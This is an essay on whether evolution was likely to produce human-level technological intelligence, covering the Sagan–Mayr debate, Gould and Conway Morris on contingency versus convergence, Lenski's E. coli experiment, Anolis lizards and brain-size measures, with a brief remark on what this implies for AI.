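# Was human-level intelligence bound to evolve? The case, the critics and what follows for AI

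## The dispute, and what "inevitable" can mean

Biologists and astronomers have argued for decades about whether evolution was likely to produce a species as intelligent as humans. The inevitability thesis is the claim that, given animals and enough time, we should expect evolution to produce human-level technological intelligence, meaning a species' ability to build complex technology and keep improving it. Supporters point to the growth of brains over geological time and to clever animals in widely separated groups. Critics reply that only one species has reached that level in about four billion years of life, and that the apparent trend comes from tracing history back from our own species. Many of the people in this debate want to know whether other planets hold civilizations. The debate also bears on artificial intelligence, because how easily evolution reached human-level intelligence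 is some evidence, perhaps weak, about how hard it is to reach by design.

### Sagan against Mayr

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr set out the two sides in a newsletter in 1995, and the Planetary Society reprinted the exchange as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). They were debating SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which uses radio telescopes to look for signals from other civilizations. Both men agreed that planets are plentiful and that life probably arises on many of them, but they disagreed about how likely life is to evolve intelligence once it exists.

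Sagan granted that evolution does not plan for intelligence billions of years ahead. But he wrote that, all else equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". He also believed that fossils show a general rise in intelligence over time.

Mayr answered by counting how many lines of life had become intelligent. Life began about 3.8 billion years ago, and for the next two billion years it consisted only of prokaryotes, simple cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria. They split into perhaps 50 to 100 lines, none of which became intelligent. Cells with a nucleus appeared about 1.8 billion years ago and gave rise to fungi, plants and animals. No fungi or plants became intelligent. Animals today fall into at least 28 phyla, groups that each share a basic body plan. Mayr credited only one phylum with intelligence, the chordates, which include all animals with backbones. He added the cephalopods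 (octopuses, squid and their relatives) "doubtfully". Among the chordates he found high intelligence only in one small branch of the primates. By his guess as many as 50 billion species have lived, and only one has founded a civilization. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved scores of times. Mayr could think of two explanations for the difference: natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

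Part of Sagan's reply was weak. He wrote that bacteria and other single-celled organisms did evolve smartness, since they are our ancestors. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver pointed out in *Paleontological Tests* (2007) that Mayr meant the bacteria that stayed bacteria after the human line split from theirs. Those bacteria have evolved for some three billion years without developing high intelligence.

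Sagan's arithmetic was better than Mayr's, because Mayr counted species when the question was about planets. Suppose that each species has a one-in-50-billion chance of becoming technological, and that a planet produces 50 billion species. The average planet then gets one technological species, and if the chances are independent, about 63% of such planets get at least one. The figure that Mayr took as proof of "utter improbability" is therefore compatible with civilizations on most planets with life. Sagan argued that if we can extrapolate from Earth, planets with many species should produce a technological one well within the lifetime of their star, and if we can't, Mayr's one-in-50-billion argument fails too.

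This criticism of Mayr seems right, but it does not establish Sagan's own view. Nobody knows the chance per species, and we were certain to find a success on our own planet, because the question can only be asked where intelligence has evolved. But Sagan still sketched a curve on which the chance of technical intelligence reaches about 50% when a planetary system is 5 billion years old and approaches 100% by 10 billion. He based these numbers on the assumption that Earth, which took about 4.6 billion years, is typical, and did not derive them.

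### The biology

Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Over generations, traits that help with survival and reproduction under local conditions become more common. A bigger brain spreads only where its benefits at the time outweigh the large amount of energy needed to grow and run it. On the blog Why Evolution Is True, the geneticist Jerry Coyne recalls telling his vet that his pet skunk was dim. The vet replied that it was perfectly adapted for being a skunk. Selection can also make animals simpler. Tapeworms, for example, descend from free-living worms and have lost their digestive and nervous systems.

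A lineage is an ancestral population together with its descendants. Any two lineages share a last common ancestor, the most recent population from which both descend. For humans and octopuses, that ancestor lived about 550 million years ago and was possibly a slug-like creature, according to the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET. So where is he?*. It had no camera eye, which uses a lens to focus an image on a retina. Humans and octopuses both have camera eyes, so their lineages must have evolved them separately. Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose last common ancestor lacked it. Porpoises, fish and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs also separately evolved fins and streamlined bodies, and sabre-toothed hunters evolved among both placental and marsupial mammals.

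An outcome is contingent, by contrast, when it depends on particular earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. *Spare thoughts on contingency*, a post on the philosophy of palaeontology blog Extinct, adds that calling an outcome contingent draws attention to the sequence of unique events behind it, as well as saying that it might not have happened.

Two biologists disagree about what would have happened to mammals if an asteroid had not struck 65 million years ago, at the end of the age of dinosaurs. Coyne thinks they would probably still be small nocturnal insect-eaters. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris told the physicist Sean Carroll (2022), in a podcast interview, that mammals were already diversifying while the dinosaurs were alive and that some of them ate baby dinosaurs. He argued that a cooling of the planet some 30 million years after the impact would have given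 mammals their opportunity anyway, and that the impact only brought their rise forward by about 50 million years. Nobody can rerun history without the asteroid, and the fossils do not settle the disagreement.

### From Simpson to Conway Morris

George Gaylord Simpson, a leading twentieth-century evolutionary biologist, wrote the founding text of the sceptical side, "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids", in 1964. He multiplied four probabilities: that suitable planets exist, that life arises on them, that this life evolves in a predictable way, and that such evolution leads to humanoids. He judged the first fair, the second far lower but appreciable, the third exceedingly small and the last almost negligible. Conway Morris (2003) notes in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* that Simpson was willing to concede that the universe is large enough to hold many planets with life. Simpson objected to what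 people supposed would follow from that.

Simpson used "humanoid" to mean a being with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its anatomy, but he did not always keep to this meaning. The astronomy writer David Darling quotes Simpson's conclusion that with a different causal chain "Homo sapiens would not exist". That is almost certainly true, but it leaves open whether some other species would have become technological instead.

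Simpson also argued, in a passage the anthropologist Irven DeVore quotes in Counterbalance's *Could E.T. Call Home?*, that if human origins were inevitable under the precise conditions of our actual history, a repetition elsewhere is less likely, since no other planet will have had those conditions. "Inevitable" can mean that the exact starting point fixed the result, or that a wide range of starting points would have led to it. The inevitability thesis depends on the second meaning. The first is like a ball on a knife-edge ridge, whose exact position determines which side it falls down, but which a tiny nudge would send into another valley. The second is like a ball in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom wherever it starts.

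Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that human-level intelligence was not bound to evolve. He drew on the Burgess Shale, a deposit in the Canadian Rockies that preserves soft-bodied animals from just over 500 million years ago. Most of those kinds of animal died out, and Gould thought luck had decided which ones survived. He imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again, a thought experiment that biologists have since tried on a small scale with microbes. Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes him as saying that, from the same starting point, the chance of anything like human intelligence becomes "vanishingly small". He held that historians of life could explain each step after the fact but could not have predicted it.

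He was still open to SETI. In 1982 he signed a petition, organized by Sagan, which held that only a search, not an argument from first principles, could settle whether extraterrestrial intelligence exists. The two positions are compatible because, with a very large number of planets, intelligence could exist elsewhere even if the chance on each planet is very small.

Conway Morris had done much of the Burgess Shale research that Gould relied on, but drew the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). The philosopher Michael Ruse explains the book's reasoning in a review. Most conceivable bodies do not work. Animals have no wheels, for instance, because wheels need hard, flat surfaces and much of the natural world is mud. Selection keeps pushing organisms into the limited set of forms that do work, so different lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones. Conway Morris applies this to minds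 as well as to teeth and eyes. If humans had not evolved, he writes, "something more-or-less identical would have emerged sooner or later". He calls the universe lonely in the book's subtitle, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, because he thinks the origin of life was highly improbable.

Ruse thinks Gould belittled natural selection, but he doubts that a niche, or way of making a living, already existed for conscious, cultural beings before they evolved. He cites the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who argued that organisms create their niches as much as they discover them. This doubt need not extend to every case of convergence. Coyne, who rejects inevitability, accepts that the sea had room for streamlined fish-eaters before porpoises and ichthyosaurs evolved. Several lineages came to live this way, which is good evidence that the opportunity was real, whereas humans are the only evidence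 for a technological niche.

This part of the dispute involves religion. Conway Morris is a Christian, and Coyne charges that the theology of believers such as the biologist Kenneth Miller and the physicist Karl Giberson requires humanlike beings to be inevitable. That may explain why some people find the thesis attractive, but it is not an objection to the argument itself. It also does not fit Sagan, who reached a similar conclusion while attacking the idea that the universe was made for our benefit. Metanexus' *Glorious Contingency* lists the writer Robert Wright and the philosopher Daniel Dennett among Gould's other opponents.

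### Four claims of different strength

People who say that intelligence was inevitable may mean any of the following:

- The species claim: *Homo sapiens* was bound to appear.
- The Earth claim: some technological species was bound to appear on Earth.
- The animal-planet claim: a technological species is likely on most planets that have animals.
- The living-planet claim: a technological species is likely on most planets that have life of any kind.

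Almost nobody defends the species claim. Lineweaver notes that no extinct species has ever evolved a second time, which he calls Dollo's Law. Coyne argues that humans could be inevitable only if apes, primates, mammals and so on, back through dozens of ancestors, were inevitable too. His argument is strong against the species claim but much weaker against the others, since a technological species need not descend from apes. Conway Morris's phrase "more-or-less identical" comes close to the species claim, but he told Carroll in an interview that he did not care which lineage it was. He asked for some kind of warm-bloodedness, a larger brain, a way of handling objects, and tools.

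The Earth claim is the one he, Miller and Giberson make most directly. Gould denied it. Coyne says that nobody knows whether it is true, and that the evidence suggests it is not. The biologist Richard Dawkins took a position in between in his reply to the sceptic Michael Shermer, which Shermer reports in Scientific American. Dawkins accepted that if humanoids were really inevitable, we would expect them to have evolved more than once on Earth, and so he called them "fairly improbable". But he objected to jumping from there to the conclusion that they are so rare that the universe would not contain two.

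Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1960, made something close to the animal-planet claim to Lineweaver. Drake said that the complexity of the central nervous system has steadily increased, and that mass extinctions may even speed this up, because animals with better brains are better able to save themselves from sudden change. Given enough time, he said, a planet's living things can produce "not just one intelligent species, but many". His evidence is about nervous systems, so it applies only where evolution has already produced animals. The animal-planet claim is also the inevitability thesis as defined at the start, and Mayr's tally is weaker evidence against it once the bacteria, fungi and plants are excluded. That leaves one clear success among a few dozen phyla over roughly 600 million years, which is still a poor rate but far higher than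 one in 50 billion.

Getting from the Earth claim to the animal-planet claim requires assuming that animals elsewhere would resemble Earth's animals in the respects that matter. But Earth's animals inherited a common set of genes and cell types that animals on another planet would not have.

Sagan's curve expresses the living-planet claim. *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life* (2018) lists others who have used convergence to argue that intelligence is highly likely once life has begun, including the biochemist Christian de Duve and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Conway Morris has at times argued this too. When he published *The Runes of Evolution*, he told the University of Cambridge that intelligent life would emerge in any habitable zone that does not boil or freeze. He added that even if the odds were only one in a hundred,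 the galaxy would hold a very large number of intelligences. The arithmetic is sound, but a 1% chance per planet would still leave technological species rare among living planets, so it would not make them inevitable.

He also believes that we are alone in the universe. In 2003 he could explain this by the difficulty of getting life started. Later, in *The Runes of Evolution*, he said that life will evolve wherever it can. That removed his explanation, and he admitted that something "does not add up, and badly".

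### Three grades of intelligence

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "intelligence" for several abilities. Complex cognition is the flexible problem-solving, learning, planning and tool use that apes, crows, parrots, dolphins and octopuses show. Cumulative culture means learned skills and tools that each generation keeps and improves. Human-level technological intelligence goes further, and the usual test is whether the species could build a radio telescope.

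Mayr made a similar distinction when he wrote of the "very big step" from some intelligence to high intelligence. He granted that ravens, parrots, porpoises, monkeys and apes have the rudiments of intelligence, but observed that none of them had founded a civilization. Sagan thought the step was smaller. He replied that chimpanzees and bonobos already have culture and technology, since they make tools for future use and a bonobo named Kanzi had worked out how to make stone ones.

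Conway Morris is the most surprising supporter of the big step. In the Carroll interview he described experiments in which crows drop pebbles into a container to raise the water to where they can drink. When the experimenters connect the containers by a hidden tube, which conceals the cause of the rising water, young children soon catch on but the crows, he said, never do. Young chimpanzees take close to three years to learn to crack nuts with stones by watching their mothers, who do not correct them. He thinks that animals learn but, except for some ants, do not teach, and that they do not make tools in order to make other tools. In his 2022 book, *From Extraterrestrials to Animal Minds*, he adds that animal tool use does not accumulate. He presents all this as a challenge to prevailing opinion in the field, and he is reporting other people's experiments, so the question remains open.

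If he is right, his earlier argument is weaker. Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* pointed out the tension when he gave a talk on the subject in Tokyo. He had called humanoids inevitable, but was now arguing that other animals would never match human reasoning. He can hold both views without contradiction, since a kind of mind can be rare and still be likely to evolve eventually. But crows and dolphins were the evidence that evolution repeatedly moves toward human-like intelligence. The further they fall short of it, the less they show about whether evolution was likely to get all the way there.

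The radio-telescope test makes sense only as a test of what a species could build, given time to accumulate the skills. Mayr counted at least 20 human civilizations, of which one developed radio, and treated this as a further improbability. Yet the Sumerians and the Maya belonged to the same species as the people who built radio telescopes, and lacked only the accumulated knowledge. Sagan wondered whether the Aztecs would eventually have built them if Europeans had not destroyed their civilization. Mayr's own fable illustrates the problem. Imaginary aliens signal to Earth for a billion years, give up in 1900 and wrongly conclude that the planet has no intelligent life.

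### One known member, many possible routes

Sagan adopted the test because he did not want to require humans specifically. He asked for "the functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes, on land, in the sea or in the air. Lineweaver objects that this definition is so narrow that only one species on Earth meets it, yet Sagan assumes it is broad enough to include many aliens. Lineweaver considers a general group with only one known member imaginary. He argues that our closest relatives, genetically and mentally, are all on this planet, and if none of them belongs to the group, we have no reason to expect more distant beings to belong. He calls the opposing view the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, after the film in which other apes move into the "intelligence niche" once humans have vacated it.

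Lineweaver's objection proves less than he wants. Every group that convergence has filled began with a single lineage. Insects were once the only animals that flew, and a critic could then have dismissed "flying animals" as a category with one lineage, but pterosaurs, birds and bats came later. Similarity also doesn't always follow kinship. An octopus's eye is more like a human's than like the eyes of many other molluscs. Lineweaver has a stronger case for the narrower point that a group of one provides no evidence of how often evolution fills it. He acknowledges the limits of his case, and supports SETI partly because he may be wrong.

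Sagan had answered Simpson's chain of improbable steps with a reason to expect more members. He wrote that there may be many evolutionary pathways to a technological species, each unlikely, and that their sum may still be substantial. If *n* independent routes each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a probability of one in a thousand per route, that chance is about 1% for ten routes and about 95% for three thousand. So the improbability of the human route, which Simpson and Coyne document at length, does not by itself show that the outcome was improbable.

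But the answer then depends on *n* and *p*, and Sagan estimated neither. The routes also may not be independent. If they all pass through the same bottleneck, such as the first animal with a head, failure there would block every route. Sagan's reply does change which evidence is relevant. The history of how humans evolved can't settle the question, so we have to ask how many other lineages began evolving in the same direction and how far they got.

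### The argument in steps

Drake, Sagan and Conway Morris put the weight in different places, but a common argument runs through what they say.

1. Traits that evolve repeatedly are predictable. Conway Morris's catalogue of convergences is the main support. Lineweaver doubts that lineages sharing billions of years of ancestry count as separate trials.

2. Large brains and complex cognition evolved repeatedly, and brains have grown over time. Drake and Sagan take this from the fossil record, chiefly from measurements of brain size relative to body size. Critics accept that some lineages grew larger brains and deny that this amounts to a general trend.

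3. Human-level technological intelligence is a further step on the same path. Sagan's remarks about chimpanzees and bonobos suggest that he thought so. Mayr did not, and Conway Morris's later work on animal minds gives reasons against it. Without this premise, the first two support only an expectation of more animals like crows and dolphins.

4. So, given animals and enough time, one should expect evolution to produce human-level technological intelligence.

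## When repeated evolution shows that an outcome was predictable

The argument for inevitability assumes that traits which evolve repeatedly are predictable. Biologists can test this by letting identical populations of fast-breeding organisms evolve side by side in a laboratory, or by comparing lineages that evolved under similar conditions in the wild. Gould's thought experiment about replaying the tape of life inspired much of this work.

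### The tape of life

In *Wonderful Life*, Gould asks the reader to rewind history to a moment such as the time of the Burgess Shale animals, erase everything afterwards and let life run again. If every replay came out much like the real history, we would have to conclude that the real history was more or less inevitable. Gould expected the replays to differ. After a million of them, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

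*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) credits the philosopher John Beatty with noticing that Gould described replaying the tape of life in two ways, sometimes restarting from exactly the same state and sometimes with a small detail changed. The first matches "contingent" in the sense of unpredictable, since chance can lead the same starting point to different results. The second matches "contingent" in the sense of causally dependent, meaning that the result required some earlier event that did not have to happen. In living things the two usually go together. Mutations occur at random, and even a helpful one can vanish if the few individuals carrying it happen to die. The mutations that survive become part of the history on which later steps depend.

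The replay with a changed detail is more useful for testing the inevitability thesis than the exact replay. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, the philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015) point out that if the world is strictly deterministic, an exact replay must give the same result every time, so it can't show whether that result would survive a slightly different start. They call an outcome radically contingent if it depends on events that the vast majority of alternative histories would lack. At the other extreme are outcomes that many different histories would reach, just as the ball rolls to the bottom of the bowl wherever it starts.

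Gould accepted that physical laws limit the general forms of living things, and Powell and Mariscal think he would have agreed that complex swimming animals tend to be streamlined wherever they evolve. But he thought these limits were very broad and that almost everything of interest within them depended on history. Powell and Mariscal object that he never explained why the broad regularities should be uninteresting. Their objection matters here because Gould argued mainly about body plans, while the radio-telescope test does not require any particular anatomy.

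### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould lamented that nobody could perform his experiment. In 1988, a year before his book appeared, the microbiologist Richard Lenski started something like it on a small scale. He founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in identical conditions, with a limited supply of glucose as food. Each day, researchers move one-hundredth of every population to fresh medium, where it doubles six or seven times. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

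In most respects the 12 populations evolved alike. All grow faster than their ancestor, have larger cells and have much higher fitness in the flask. Mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. But half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and the populations perform very differently from one another on other foods. How repeatable evolution looks therefore depends on what one measures. Performance in the flask was highly repeatable, the affected genes were less so, and the exact mutations were hardly repeatable at all.

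The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. Biologists use this inability to help define the species. After about 31,000 generations, or 15 years, bacteria in one flask began to eat the citrate, and their population later grew several-fold. After 30 years, it was still the only one of the 12 populations to have evolved this ability, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

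Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, weighed two explanations. Citrate use might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time. Or it might need earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. To test these explanations, in work reported in 2008, he and his colleagues revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If the cause was a single rare mutation, early and late bacteria should have evolved citrate use equally often, but only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later did so. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations.

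Blount also worked out which genetic change was responsible. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. In the successful population, an accidental duplication placed a copy next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. This gave the bacteria a weak ability to use citrate, and further copies strengthened that ability.

The evolution of citrate use also depended on timing. Leon and colleagues found that using citrate would have slightly helped the original ancestor, but a rare citrate user could not have competed with other mutants that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful for a while. By the time later mutations made it slightly helpful again, competition had eased enough for the new citrate users to survive and improve.

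These results are good evidence of causal dependence. But Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, accepts that the contingency is genuine and calls it "of only parochial relevance". He notes that most other microbes can use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* sometimes gain the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. He is right about the scale, because an event can depend on luck in each population and still be almost certain to happen somewhere if there are enough populations. If one flask in twelve succeeds over a given period, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent flasks is 1 − (11/12)⁵⁰, or about 99%. The plasmids are weaker evidence for his view, because a bacterium that receives one gets a working gene that evolved elsewhere, rather than evolving the ability again.

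How hard the step is also depends on the conditions. In another laboratory study, researchers obtained new citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, though Blount and colleagues stress that this took prolonged and intense selection for that one ability. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, challenge the view that the evolution of citrate use was a case of contingency. The new mutants do not overturn the result of the restarts, but they are a reason not to treat one success in twelve as a fixed measure of how hard the change is.

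Another experiment on the same bacteria found that selection can erase the effects of history. Michael Travisano, Lenski and colleagues took bacteria from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each, and replaced the glucose with maltose, another sugar. At first the bacteria differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, because the original populations had evolved separately. Within 1,000 generations on maltose, their fitness had converged. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies covering 17 species and found that some populations converged and others did not. Convergence seemed less likely when populations had been apart for longer and had lived in more different environments.

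None of this is direct evidence about outcomes over hundreds of millions of years. For an animal that breeds once a year, 65,000 generations would take 65,000 years, about 1/7,700 of the roughly 500 million years since the Burgess Shale. The flasks also contain single cells, which do not have to build a body from an egg, and their surroundings hardly change. The experiments do show that history can keep a useful innovation out of reach for a long time, even when populations start out identical, but they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens to something like a brain.

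### Lizards on four islands

Jonathan Losos, who co-wrote the 2018 review, studied a natural experiment with more complicated animals. *Anolis* lizards colonized Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, and the Caribbean now has about 140 species of them. They include six body types, each suited to a different habitat. *Patterns, Mechanisms and Genetics of Speciation in Reptiles and Amphibians* lists them as crown-giant, trunk-crown, trunk, trunk-ground, grass-bush and twig. Lizards that live in the open tend to have long legs for sprinting, while those on branches have short legs for manoeuvring. Most of the types evolved separately on each of the four islands.

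Measurements support the impression that the same types recur. Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton*, measured the bones that 95 species use to move and found that the types had diverged along similar paths on different islands. A statistical test in *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* found significant convergence for five of the six types, all but the trunk lizards. There is also some experimental support. When researchers forced wild lizards to use narrow perches, the lizards evolved shorter limbs.

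Losos and Beatty both took the *Anolis* lizards as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal disagree because all of these lizards started with very similar bodies and ways of developing. Although the islands are separate, the lizards are too alike to test what would happen after a long rewind. If another *Anolis* species colonized another island with similar trees, we could reasonably expect short-legged twig lizards to evolve there. But we cannot infer from this evidence whether anything like a lizard would exist if we restarted the tape in the Cambrian, the period of the Burgess Shale.

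Islands with different colonists can end up with very different animals. New Zealand has no native land mammals apart from bats. Blount and colleagues list some of the animals that evolved there instead: kiwis, flightless parrots, giant eagles, giant snails and a bat that spends part of its time on the ground. The bat has come to live somewhat like a mouse, but there is otherwise little sign that a land without ground mammals evolves close substitutes for them. However, New Zealand is small, and evolution has had far less time there than in the whole history of animal life.

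### Which repetitions count

Conway Morris relies mainly on convergence between more distant relatives. Flight evolved in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He thinks it evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, within the theropods, the two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora (cats, dogs and their relatives), once in the creodonts, an extinct group of meat-eating mammals, and once among South American marsupials. Eyes that form images evolved in several animal phyla, and even the warnowiids, a group of single-celled organisms, have a camera eye.

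He needs three further assumptions to get from such a list to predictability. Many lineages must face the same problem, it must have only a few good solutions, and selection must be able to reach them from different starting bodies. Any of these assumptions can be false. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside wood and pull them out, but their bodies did not converge. The woodpecker uses a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger.

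Conway Morris recognises that a sceptic can always ask whether an earlier step was likely. Even if theropods were likely to produce something like a bird, theropods themselves might have been unlikely. He answers with *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile that closely resembled some theropods but was not a dinosaur. This resemblance makes the theropod shape look less like an accident, though a sceptic can still ask how likely reptiles of that general kind were.

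Another problem is that biologists count the successes but rarely know the number of attempts. Five origins of sabre teeth would be strong evidence of predictability if six lineages had faced the right conditions, but much weaker evidence if 500 had. Powell and Mariscal mention about 70 lineages with eyespots, simple patches that detect light, the vast majority of which never evolved a distinct lens. They argue that this does not support Gould's claim that important outcomes would fail to recur even in thousands of replays of evolution, because a few truly separate origins within one history count heavily against it. But a defender of inevitability must also show that a given planet would have enough attempts to make the trait likely to appear, even if each attempt had a low chance of success.

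Powell and Mariscal also sort repetitions by their cause. Sometimes selection keeps acting on the same inherited way of building a body, which could easily have been different. They call this Gouldian repetition, because Gould's theory predicts it, and they call the other cases true convergence. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, and flowers specialized for beetles have evolved more than 20 times. These are high counts, but a replay without ants or beetles would contain neither. A few origins in very different bodies can therefore be better evidence than dozens among close relatives. To weigh a case, they use three criteria:

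- Specificity is the number of features that the separate versions share. Almost any animal has some way of sensing its surroundings, and Gould could happily accept that. A camera eye, with its cornea, lens and retina, is much more specific.
- Independence is high when the lineages did not inherit the machinery that produces the similarity. How distantly they are related is a rough guide to this.
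- Scope depends on how common the necessary conditions are. Light and water are probably widespread in the universe, but beetles may exist only on Earth. A trait can be no more widespread than the rarest thing it needs.

Powell's later book, *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), defends part of Gould's view but argues that cognition may be an exception.

Image-forming eyes do well on all three criteria. The *Anolis* body types fail on independence, and the streamlined shape is too unspecific to count against Gould's view. Human-level technological intelligence is also unspecific, which in principle helps the inevitability thesis, since different structures can often do the same job. Insects, for example, have evolved ears with a vibrating membrane more than 20 times, on their bodies, wings and legs, and vertebrates evolved a similar ear by a very different developmental route. If we count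 any organ that detects sound vibrations, hearing is even more repeatable. But the criteria apply only to outcomes that have evolved repeatedly, and human-level technological intelligence has evolved only once, so the first premise can only support predictions about its possible ingredients, such as large brains and complex cognition.

### Shared genes

It is hard to judge whether a trait evolved independently, because distant relatives often use the same genes to build it. Vertebrates and arthropods both use the gene *Pax-6* to start eye development, and their last common ancestor probably already had two kinds of light-sensitive cell. Gould thought that such shared genes undermined the claim that eyes evolved independently. Powell and Mariscal reply that this ancestor probably had no complex eye, and that *Pax-6* starts the process without determining the shape of the lens or retina. In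 their view, complex eyes evolved separately, although the light-sensitive cell may have evolved only once.

In other cases a shared gene does produce the repeated change. Stickleback fish in isolated lakes separately lost much of their pelvic armour by switching off the same gene, *Pitx1*. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo 2015) describes a survey of animals, plants and yeasts in which similar traits had often evolved through separate mutations in the same genes. This makes evolution more predictable for organisms that have those genes, but it tells us less about organisms that lack them.

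### How independent are Earth's lineages?

Lineweaver takes the point about shared inheritance much further. The animals that evolved eyes separately had been apart for about 500 million years, but their ancestors had shared some 3,500 million years of evolution before that, so only about 12% of their history was independent. When they split, they already had the same basic biochemistry, the same light-sensitive proteins and many of the same ways of switching genes on and off. He compares them to inventors sharing a workshop and tools. By his measure, humans and dolphins, which shared an ancestor about 85 million years ago, have been independent for only about 2% of their history.

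The percentage itself is not very informative. For most of those 3,500 million years our ancestors were single cells, with no brain or lens whose evolution could be constrained by earlier history. If the single-celled stage had lasted twice as long, the percentage would be lower, but the eyes of octopuses and humans would be no more alike in origin. The important factors are which useful parts the last common ancestor passed on and how far those parts narrowed the later possibilities.

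Lineweaver's argument about those parts is more serious. He thinks that animals inherited a limited set of genetic "toggle switches", so we should expect thousands of lineages to flip some of the same ones. What looks like selection pushing every lineage towards a big brain may just result from the limited set of switches. But while a shared set of genes affects which changes are available, and can make short legs easy to evolve, it does not explain why the short-legged *Anolis* lizards are the ones that live on twigs. Selection explains that, because it affects which of the available changes spread.

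His objection therefore has different consequences for Earth and for other planets. Let *K* stand for the starting kit of Earth's animals, meaning their inherited genes, cells and ways of building a body. For any outcome *O*, the chance that it evolves on a planet with animals is

P(*O*) = P(*K*) × P(*O* | *K*) + P(not *K*) × P(*O* | not *K*).

Here P(*O* | *K*) is the chance of the outcome given a kit like ours, and P(*O* | not *K*) is its chance given a different one. Repeated evolution on Earth is direct evidence only about P(*O* | *K*). That is the right probability for judging whether some technological species was bound to appear on Earth, provided that we imagine replaying evolution from a time when the kit already existed. The lineages' shared kit is not a problem here, because any replay from that point would start with it too. Blount and colleagues find that close relatives generally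 evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones do, which fits the idea that a shared kit makes evolution more repeatable.

For other planets, we also need to know how common such kits are and what animals without them can do. Suppose that P(*O* | *K*) is 90%, but only 1% of planets with animals have a kit like ours. Those planets then contribute less than one percentage point to the overall chance of *O*. The rest depends on P(*O* | not *K*), and repeated evolution on Earth gives us little evidence about that. Animals may also be unlikely to evolve in the first place. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues note in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (2025) that some researchers consider the origin of cells with a nucleus so unlikely that it could limit complex life elsewhere.

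The gap is smaller for traits that solve a problem set by physics. Light travels in straight lines on every planet, and water resists a fast swimmer in the same way, so eyes and streamlined bodies could be common even among animals with very different genes. The argument is harder to make for large brains, because their benefit depends on an animal's food, its rivals and the body it already has, which all come from its planet's history.

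## Have brains grown over geological time?

The second premise of the argument for inevitability begins with the claim that brains have grown over time. Lineweaver traces Drake's and Sagan's confidence in this claim to Harry Jerison, who spent several decades measuring the skulls of living and fossil animals. Brain tissue rots, but a mammal's brain nearly fills its skull, so the cavity shows roughly how big the brain was.

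### Brain size for body size

An elephant's brain is heavier than a human's, but the elephant also has a much heavier body to run. Jerison therefore compared each animal's brain with the brain one would expect in an average animal of the same weight. The result is the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

EQ = *E* / (*k* × *M*ᵇ)

*E* is the animal's brain mass and *M* its body mass. The exponent *b* describes how steeply brain mass rises with body mass, and the constant *k* is set so that the average living mammal scores 1. Jerison used 2/3 for *b* and 0.12 for *k*, with masses in grams. With that exponent, an animal twice as heavy as another would be expected to have a brain about 59% heavier.

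Among living primates, brain mass ranges from 1.8 g in the grey mouse lemur of Madagascar to 1,330 g in humans (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010, *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*). For a human weighing 65 kg, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 g, so the EQ is 1,330/194, or about 6.9. For a mouse lemur weighing 60 g, the expected mass is about 1.84 g, so the EQ is about 1. The human brain is about 740 times as heavy as the lemur's, but only about seven times as heavy once we allow for body size.

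Biologists disagree on the exponent in the EQ formula. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) explain that 2/3 would be expected if brain size follows the body's surface area, and 3/4 if it follows the brain's energy needs. The choice changes how species compare. With 3/4, the human EQ is only about 3.9 times the mouse lemur's, whatever constant the formula uses.

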